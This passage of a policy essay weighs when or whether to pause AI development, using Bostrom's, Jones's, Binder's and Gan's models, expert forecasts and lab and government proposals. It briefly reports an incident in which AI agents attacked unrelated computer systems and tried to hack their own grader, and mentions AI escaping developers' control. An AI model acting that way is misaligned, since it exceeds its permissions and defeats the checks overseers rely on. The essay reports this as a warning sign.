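The panel also forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. That difference of 1.15 million deaths in a single year is large, but it is only about 2% of current annual deaths from all causes.

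The experts imagined two worlds that may differ in more than AI, so their forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cause 1.15 million deaths in 2050. A world with rapid AI progress might also have more stable politics or spend more on science, and it could keep those advantages even if a government then slowed AI. Many panellists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Others thought AI could reduce that poverty.

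AI keeps improving in the slow scenario, so it isn't a pause either. A company that delayed AGI could still let hospitals and drug researchers use its existing models. To estimate what would be lost by delaying AGI, the institute would have to compare the same world with and without the delay.

### When the benefit is wealth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a different benefit of AI, faster economic growth. In his model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes people richer but has the same small chance of causing extinction each year. This is a state risk, whereas the launch in Bostrom's model is a single step.

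Let *g* be the yearly growth in consumption, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds *g* and puts *v* at risk with probability *δ*, so the planner should stop when:

*v* = *g* / *δ*

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have less use for extra money and more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year and *v* starts at 6, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10.

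If doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra pound is worth to them, *v* rises by 0.1 a year and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. If people survive, they end up about 55 times richer, but the total chance of extinction is 33%. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

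Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, so such a model can't give policymakers a precise date. Bostrom reports that Jones accepts much more risk when AI also lowers death rates. This makes sense because extra years of life, unlike extra goods, keep their value as people get richer. In *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), Houlden extended the model to let safety improve during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best length of pause, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

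### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the impersonal view. It estimates that the galaxies around ours could support about 10²³ people, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. It still concludes that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

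That calculation leaves out the danger that something else destroys humanity during the delay. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. The same safety gain is then worth a delay of about ten years rather than ten million.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, includes this danger. Humanity's chance of a good future is the chance that it survives until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. If *λ* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when:

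(yearly fall in risk) / (1 − *P*) = *λ*

Humanity should therefore wait until the yearly percentage increase in its chance of a successful launch falls to the background rate of extinction. This is almost the same as Bostrom's 2026 rule, except that *λ* replaces *m*₀ if *m*₁ is small enough to ignore. On the person-affecting view, about 2.5% of the people whom waiting is meant to help die each year, whereas on the impersonal view the only downside of waiting is the small chance that everyone dies.

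If the risk from AGI falls by 10% a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1%, as in Binder's figures, humanity should launch AGI when its risk has dropped to about 0.9%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 38 years instead of 9.4. If the background risk were 0.01%, it would take about 60 years. These waits are long but finite. Where some background risk always remains, extinction is eventually certain without AGI, so even a dangerous launch is better than never launching.

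Binder also considers a government that cares mainly about its own survival. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it should be willing to launch AGI at a risk of about 9%. Sharing a new safety technique could therefore backfire if it made AGI safe enough for that government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* does not accept the astronomical numbers at all. It points out that an asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might settle the galaxies itself. On this view, extinction by AI would be a terrible loss for the people alive now, but not an astronomical one. The essay accepts a one-year delay that lowers extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowers it by one point. Bostrom's 2026 rule leads to the same two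 conclusions.

The argument works only if the AIs' future would be about as good as humanity's. If it were even 1% worse, the loss would still equal 10²¹ lives. The essay's stronger point is that nobody can show that a delay now would still make a predictable difference in a billion years. That is a good reason to distrust very large numbers, but a much weaker reason to ignore the next few generations.

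### Objections to the 2026 paper

Most critics of the 2026 paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* object to its person-affecting view. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader said that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

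Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a better view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Even if both points are true, they don't necessarily support an early launch, because few governments would see the end of their country as only the death of its current citizens.

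The criticism is strongest where a small change in values changes the model's answer. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait eleven years, and the chance of extinction would drop from about 19% to 6%. Every launch in Bostrom's basic table moved back by at least four years. The short waits therefore depend on the assumption that existing people won't give up even a small part of a very long life.

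Bostrom notes that the risk in the 97% limit could also stand for the share of people the launch kills. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. He answers this objection by saying that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people on purpose may differ morally from allowing a risky technology. That is fair, but it means the 97% figure can't justify a launch.

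The mathematician Olle Häggström adds that the paper doesn't mention consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He was shocked that Bostrom, a leading thinker on existential risk, seemed to favour speed, though Bostrom had already said in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed. On LessWrong, Bostrom told another critic that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who makes it, but that doesn't answer Häggström's question about who has the right to choose.

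Other readers complained that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Adding them would make a failed launch worse and justify a longer wait. Readers also asked why Bostrom gave no probability that medicine will defeat ageing without AGI. He agreed that progress against ageing would lengthen the best wait, and his paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall before the launch. Such progress matters most if AGI is decades away, because medicine will have longer to improve.

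### The rate nobody has measured

All of these waiting times depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured this, and works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In this scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months, and would need about 17 months to bring the risk from its final model down to roughly 1% a month.

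In Gan's scenario, a rival will catch up if development takes more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the safety work alone would take 34 months, so the company would have to break either the safety limit or the deadline.

Halving the danger every 2.9 months means cutting it by about 94% a year. At that rate, with a starting risk of 75%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about a year and a half. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the wait is 13 years, and if it falls by 1% a year, the wait is 8 years. The comparison is rough because the danger in Gan's model builds up during development instead of coming from a single launch. Waiting a year could help show which rate is closest to the truth, but only if researchers learn to measure the risk itself.

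## Does not knowing the date favour a pause now, later or not at all?

Bostrom's and Gan's calculations begin when AGI is ready or nearly ready. Governments and companies have to think about pausing before then, when nobody can say whether AGI is two or forty years away. People draw three different conclusions from this uncertainty.

Some say that AGI is probably far off, so a pause now would be premature because it would hold back useful products to guard against machines that nobody knows how to build. Others say that AGI may be near, so waiting for proof of danger is reckless, because the first clear proof could be the disaster itself. Others agree that AGI is probably far off, but conclude that there is time to develop the ability to pause, including the laws, inspectors and treaties that take years to set up.

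One person can accept much of all three arguments. Someone whose median date for AGI is 2060 may still see a 10% chance of it arriving within five years. She could think a pause would probably be unnecessary, worry about the 10%, and want governments to train inspectors either way. Her choice depends on how likely the early date is, how much would be lost by pausing, and whether she can expect a warning in time.

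### Which step is irreversible?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step deserves extra caution when people expect to learn more. Suppose a town can log an old forest for a profit of 10. Keeping it will turn out to be worth either 15 or 3, with equal chances, and the town will know which in a year. Keeping the forest is worth 9 on average, so if the town had to decide for good today, it should log.

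But the town can also wait. In a year it can keep the forest if the forest turns out to be worth 15, or log it for 10 if it turns out to be worth 3, which gives an average of 12.5. Waiting is better than logging now for 10 unless the delay loses more than 2.5. This difference of 2.5 is the option value, the worth of keeping the choice open. It disappears if the town learns nothing during the year.

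Building AGI looks irreversible, as logging a forest is. Nobody could undo the loss of control over a superhuman system, whereas a company that doesn't build AGI this year can build it next year. But delay also causes permanent losses. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. A country that gives up its lead may also never regain it.

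A temporary pause could also become permanent if nobody agrees on when it should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks they see and how best to deal with them, as a step towards agreeing on when development could continue. It predicts that experts would give many contradictory answers today, but that their beliefs will converge as the risks become clearer.

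The losses from delay grow with its length, while a catastrophe could destroy everything at once. Option value therefore supports a short pause just before a dangerous step, if people use the time to learn something. It gives much less support to a ban with no end date. It also gives little support to a pause today if AGI is decades away, because next year's models would not be the irreversible step. Timing a pause is difficult because nobody knows which model will be that step.

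### Pausing now or waiting for a warning

Suppose that AGI is near with probability *q*. A pause costs *c*, and it saves *B* if AGI is near and nothing if it is far. A government can pause now, or it can wait for a warning, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control. If AGI is near, there is a chance *w* that the warning comes in time and that the government heeds it. The two plans are worth:

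pause now = *qB* − *c*

wait = *qw*(*B* − *c*)

Pausing now is better if:

*qB*(1 − *w*) > *c*(1 − *qw*)

The left side is the expected loss from warnings that come too late or that the government ignores, and the right side is what the government can expect to save by not pausing until it has to.

If *B* is 10 and *c* is 1, the results are:

| Chance that AGI is near | Pause now | Wait, if *w* is 50% | Wait, if *w* is 80% | Pause now if *w* is below |
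|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.50 | 0.23 | 0.36 | Never |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 56% |
| 50% | 4.00 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 89% |

At 20%, pausing now is slightly better if the government has a 50% chance of getting a timely warning and acting on it, but waiting is better if that chance is 80%. So two people who agree about the date can disagree about a pause if one trusts governments more. At 5%, waiting is better however unreliable the government is.

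Events in 2026 give some evidence about *w*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, took this as a warning. He thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing within 6 to 12 months, and he called on the industry to slow down.

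*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected a slowdown, and that the president said "whoever wins AI, wins". The incident did little damage. A worse one might get a stronger response, but it might also leave less time to respond.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes a late pause is as useful as an early one. If *q* is 20% and *w* is 80%, pausing now is better if a late pause saves less than about 73% of *B*. The example also ignores false alarms, although these matter less. With the same numbers, waiting is still better unless false alarms trigger a pause in more than 55% of the cases where AGI is far.

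A pause now could also change *w*. It would give officials practice, but it would delay the more capable systems that might provide the warning. If nothing happened for years afterwards, people might refuse to pause again. The example also assumes that somebody can impose a pause on everyone who matters and that the world is no more dangerous when the pause ends.

### Gan's model of the last stage

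A government that waits for the right moment still has to know how long it can afford to pause. Gan asks whether it could promise both a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a deadline, which keeps every stage of development ahead of a rival. The main inputs, some of them chosen only for illustration, are:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Time from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work | 18 months at full speed |
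| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% |
| Lead over the nearest rival | 12 months |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months |
| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 45% customers, 5% safety |
| Risk ceiling | About 1.6% a month for each of three companies |

The main policy in the paper uses up the company's whole lead. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not make its AI more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Each milestone comes exactly a year later, and the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%.

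Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. That average understates how hard the policy would be, because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company would probably need public money to survive that long without sales, and hospitals and businesses that already relied on its models would have to do without them.

Both the 8% and the ceiling depend on how productive safety research is. Gan derives a central value from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The policy meets both limits if productivity is at least 69% of that value, and the 8% is the risk at that minimum. Below 57% of the central value, no policy can meet both, and between 57% and 69% Gan doesn't know whether one could. A government sure of the central value could choose a cheaper plan that starts with seven and a half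 months of safety research. Customers would lose 4.1% over five years, and the risk would again be 8%.

Keeping the monthly risk below the ceiling would not make AI safe. If a company stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% is much lower because the monthly risk is close to the ceiling only at the end.

The model covers only the last stage before superhuman AI, so it can't be used to decide whether a government should pause in 2026 if the Automated Coder is due in 2045. But Gan also tests when a 12-month pause should begin, and the results suggest what that decision would depend on. If safety knowledge keeps its value as AI improves, the best time is the start of the 18 months. If half the knowledge is lost along the way and research becomes three times as productive, the best time is the ninth month. Over twenty years,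 researchers would probably lose more of what they had learned and have much better systems to study. Extending the model this far is speculative, but it favours saving a pause for later if AGI is distant.

### Rivals who keep going

The most common objection to a pause is that somebody else will catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. A pause by the United States alone can therefore gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

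A country can use up its lead in AI only once. If it pauses alone in 2027 and AGI turns out to be another twenty years away, it may have no lead left when a pause would do the most good. This is probably the best reason for someone with a long timeline to oppose pausing alone today.

The AI Futures Project has three replies. China may also want to develop AI safely, and might follow the American example. If it doesn't, the United States can speed up again before losing its lead. Security at American companies is currently so poor that a foreign government could steal a superhuman system soon after they built it, so a country that slowed down while improving its security might end up further ahead.

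Each side's best choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses this for two parties deciding whether to let AI build its own successors. A simple version with invented payoffs shows why the size of the danger matters. If two companies both hold back, each gets 7. If either starts, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Without a catastrophe, a company that starts alone gets 10 and the other gets 2, while if both start, each gets 6.

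Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Starting alone is worth 8, more than the 7 each company gets if both hold back, and starting is also better if the other company has started. Both therefore start and expect 4.8 each, which is less than if both had held back. Only a rule with penalties would stop them. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, starting alone is worth only 6, so each company will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Inspectors who could confirm that nobody had started might then be enough.

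Some people at AI companies seem to think they are in this situation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can slow down safely on their own, and are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

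### Stockpiled chips

Companies might keep buying chips during a pause and use them all when it ends. At the rate in Gan's scenario, a company would have four times as much computing power after one year and 64 times as much after three. Development could then move faster than it would have without the pause. The AI Futures Project takes this danger seriously for long international agreements, and its proposal for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction". It worries less about a short domestic pause.

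The jump need not make things worse. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the last stage, during which safety researchers learn nothing. The pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, because a company with more chips spends less time operating each dangerous model before moving to the next. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the chance.

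This result relies on the assumption that the danger of moving to a stronger model doesn't depend on how quickly a company does it. That seems too optimistic, because a company that moves through several generations of AI in a few weeks would have less time to notice one of them misbehaving. It would be safer to let companies sell the use of their chips during a pause but limit how quickly they can return to capability research, though that would make the pause longer and harder to enforce.

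### Having something to study

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because safety researchers would not have known how to use the time. The models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly. He compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

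His argument is strongest if AGI will resemble today's models. Anyone who expects AGI in 2060, from methods nobody has invented yet, could make the same argument about 2026 that he makes about 2023. Early research can still be useful, though. Researchers in 2023 could have worked on theory or on ways of checking what companies do with their chips, and both can take longer than a year or two.

A slowdown can do harm if researchers learn nothing from it. In one of Gan's tests, a rule limits the computing power companies have for capability research, which lengthens the last stage from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, the chance of catastrophe rises by about five percentage points, because the state risk builds up for longer.

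### Pausing badly

As Gan notes, Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes the build-up of unused computing power. Another danger is bad timing. If a government stops AI research in 2027 and sees no sign of danger by 2032, voters may not accept a second pause. Research could also move to countries or companies that take fewer precautions.

Waiting until the last moment can also go wrong. The AI Futures Project points out that a government might change its mind before then, or experts might argue for so long about whether AI had reached the agreed level that it passed a more dangerous one. An early, mild slowdown would set a precedent and show officials what works. But the group also sees a disadvantage in starting early, because a fixed limit on research gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when AI is more dangerous and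 can help with safety research.

Some of these problems would be smaller if a rule had little effect until AI began to improve quickly. Under one of the group's proposals, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI is improving slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows the company. The rule slows the company considerably if AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, because the old model is then much worse than a new one. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and someone who expects it in 2028 could both support the rule, because the first would expect it to have very little effect for decades.

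### From a ban to a speed limit

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than a pause and propose an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, though they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. On their view the date hardly matters. If *B* in the worked example were 1,000 instead of 10, pausing now would beat waiting whenever the chance that AGI is near was above about 0.5%, even if *w* were 80%. People who reject the ban mostly disagree with them about how dangerous AI is, how quickly safety research can help, or whether anyone could enforce the ban.

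The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because the prohibition depends on these conditions rather than a fixed period, it doesn't require a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The same conditions would apply in 2028 and in 2080. But the statement doesn't specify how much agreement is enough, so the prohibition might never end if a few respected scientists always object.

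The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Its August paper describes what the United States could do alone, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would temporarily stop them from improving their best models.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
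3. Ban companies from using their newest models for AI research, the nine-month rule. The group would choose either this or the minimum shares.
4. Limit the risk that each company may take, for example to 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

In August the group agreed that aggressive slowing would be right once the Automated Coder arrived, but disagreed about whether to start immediately. It attributed the disagreement partly to its members' different forecasts of when the Automated Coder would arrive.

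By December the group was less divided. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach an international deal. He adds that if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The change came soon after the group moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and it matches the result of the worked example when *q* rises and *w* does not. The group also advises against relying on risk assessments for now, although in August it called them its best guess at the ideal system. Gan's risk ceiling is a version of that system.

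Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe AI is possible. In September he set out three steps for pacing AI: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

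Lifland likes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. Using the AI Futures Project's model, and assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, he estimates its median effects:

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

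These estimates are very uncertain, but even the larger delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. His other measures might make up some of the difference. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short and that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, so he considers an agreement with China essential. Their disagreement is therefore about how much safety research can achieve in a given time.

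### How many people want to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in November favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. "Slowing or stopping" covers everything from Amodei's waiting period to a worldwide ban, so the result shows concern about the pace of development but not support for any particular proposal.

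People can also want a slower pace without expecting AGI soon or fearing extinction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes what more than 4,000 AI researchers wrote when asked what worried them most. Existential threats were not their main concern. A researcher who thinks AGI is fifty years away could still want to slow down because of what AI is doing now.

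The American public is at least as wary. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of the 2,000 adults polled did not support developing human-level AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the later polls came from several pollsters and found similar concern. Support could fall once a pause began, because it is easier to favour a slowdown in a poll than to give up an AI service one uses every day.

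### Building the power to pause

A government can prepare for a pause without deciding when to have one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say society may need "the option to buy time", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

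Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reach a similar conclusion, though they worry more about overregulation. They want governments to avoid regulating too much in the short term while building the ability to regulate well if necessary. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are more sceptical of the employees' letter. They recommend policies that governments would be unlikely to regret if the danger turned out smaller than feared.

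The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could impose a simple pause today with little preparation, but that more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Officials could choose and vet auditors in advance, practise checking how companies use their chips, and, as a trial, require companies to spend 5–20% of their computing power on safety. An agreement with China would need stronger checks, including devices that monitor data centres and ways to find hidden chips.

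The worked example gives a rough idea of how much preparation is worth. If AGI has a 20% chance of being near, preparation that raises *w* from 50% to 80% increases the value of the best plan from 1 to 1.44. It is then worthwhile if its downsides are less than 44% as large as those of a pause. Someone who gives a near date only a 5% chance should not pause now, but should still accept downsides from preparation up to about 14% as large as those of a pause.

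The kind of preparation someone chooses should also depend on when they expect AGI. Devices that monitor the chips of 2026 will probably be useless in 2050, and if no pause comes for decades, today's auditors will have retired. Someone who expects AGI to be decades away should therefore put more of the money into laws that apply to any kind of AI, and into an inspectorate with enough ordinary work to keep its skills current.

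## How should present harms be weighed against distant risks?

Money and staff that a government sets aside for a danger in 2060 can't help the people AI is harming now. Someone who has just lost a job to AI could reasonably ask why officials are training inspectors for machines that may not exist for decades.

### Mars and the asteroid

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for leaving a distant danger alone. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation may be a serious problem there in a few hundred years, if people have settled the planet, but nobody can do anything useful about it today. He was more worried about AI taking people's jobs. He repeated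 the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

Ng said that dangerous AI is hundreds or even thousands of years away and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. The second claim could be true even if dangerous AI were only thirty years away. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, read his comparison mainly as this doubt about whether early work can achieve anything.

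In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019 that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. Suppose a deflector is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 40 years to build. Engineers who start in 2027 will finish in time in all three cases. If they start in 2040, they have a one in three chance of being late, and if they start in 2055, the chance is two in three.

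The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim about distance but a weaker answer to the claim about productive work. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and impact date, and engineers would know roughly what to do. In the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers knew none of this about AGI.

Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there. His argument is more persuasive in 2026 than it was in 2019 because researchers now have misbehaving AI agents to study. If AGI will come from methods nobody has invented yet, Ng's doubt about early work still applies to much technical research, but it applies less to training officials or drafting laws.

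### Reasons to give a distant risk less weight

Different reasons for caring less about a distant danger lead to different discounts, and sometimes to different decisions, but people often combine them into one yearly discount.

One possible reason to give present harms more weight is caring less about people who live later, which economists call pure time preference. At a rate of 1% a year, a death fifty years from now counts for about 60% as much as a death today. Many philosophers find this hard to defend, because the date of a death doesn't seem to change how bad it is.

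Another reason is that work goes out of date. If a piece of research has a 3% chance of becoming useless each year, the share of its value that survives fifty years is, on average:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Even someone who cares about a death in 2076 as much as a death today should expect to lose 78% of the research's value.

A 3% pure time preference would also leave 22%, but it would lead to a different decision. A funder who worries about work going out of date can save the money and spend it closer to 2076. Saving doesn't help a funder who cares less about later people, because those people will still live later. That funder should spend the money on people alive now.

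The rate at which work loses value also depends on the kind of work. A safety test for today's chatbots might lose 30% of its value a year, which would leave 3% after ten years, while a well-drafted law might lose 1% a year and keep 60% after fifty. Someone who thinks annual losses of 1% and 5% are equally likely should expect 34% of the value to remain after fifty years, rather than the 22% that would remain at the average rate of 3%.

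A third reason is that later researchers will be better equipped. Suppose a fund grows by 2% a year after inflation. In forty years it will be 2.2 times as large, and if researchers can then achieve five times as much with each pound, the money will achieve eleven times as much as it would today. The danger is just as important, but it may be better to leave the work to later researchers. Waiting is a bad plan if AGI arrives before the fund pays out, or if the work must be done before an irreversible decision.

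Poor foresight reduces a policy's expected value according to how likely the policy is to backfire, rather than by a steady percentage each year. If a policy has a 60% chance of lowering a risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it has 20% of the value it would have if it were sure to help. At even odds, it has none. Even a policy that takes effect next year can be this uncertain, while some effects fifty years away are fairly easy to predict.

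### A sure benefit against a small chance

To see how much these reasons matter, suppose that a government has £10 million to spend. It can check the AI systems that hospitals use, which is certain to save 100 lives. Or it can fund research that lowers the chance of an AI disaster in 2076 by one in ten million. The disaster would kill eight billion people, so the research saves 800 lives on average before any discount. All these numbers are invented. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

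| Assumption | Lives the research saves on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The research stays useful | 800 | Research |
| It has a 3% yearly chance of becoming useless | 174 | Research |
| Lives count 1% less for each year of delay | 106 | Research, narrowly |
| It has a 40% chance of raising the risk instead | 21 | Hospital checks |

The one-in-ten-million figure is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much a given sum lowers the risk from AI. The hospital checks would be better in every row if the true figure were one in a hundred million, and the research would be better in every row if it were one in a million. Anyone who is sure which project is better must therefore be relying on a guess.

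The case for spending on AI risk can be made by counting only existing lives, as Jones (2025) does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value each life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

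A total of $100,000 per person over twenty years is $5,000 a year. Paying that much is worthwhile only if it removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the most worth paying would be $500 per person a year. The argument also weakens if AGI is far away, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by 2076.

### Counting future generations

Longtermists believe that in today's most important decisions, the best choice is the one that does most for the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney give the usual argument that technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI now threaten humanity's entire future, and that society can do a lot to reduce the danger.

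The expected number of future lives is very large even on cautious assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a 2021 paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill supposes that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. This gives an expected 100 trillion future lives. If the research in the example protects all of them, it saves about 436,000 lives on average, even with the 3% yearly loss and the 40% chance of backfiring.

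That figure leaves out the 1% pure time preference. At 1% a year, all the lives that begin after 2076 would together count for about six billion lives today, however long humanity lasted. Someone who discounts later lives this way can still worry about extinction, but won't conclude that future generations outweigh everything else.

### Thorstad's objection

Many longtermists also think that the chance of extinction this century is high, perhaps one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk will stay high, a higher risk tends to make reducing it less valuable, even though the reverse seems obvious.

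In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, while at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth but can't affect later centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving this one rises by two percentage points. Survivors can expect five centuries of value, including this one, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 2% per century, the chance rises by 0.2 points and survivors can expect fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. The gain is the same at any level of risk, and it is never astronomical.

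Thorstad compares this to the situation of someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive it. If the danger lasts all year, that person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off trying to enjoy the time left.

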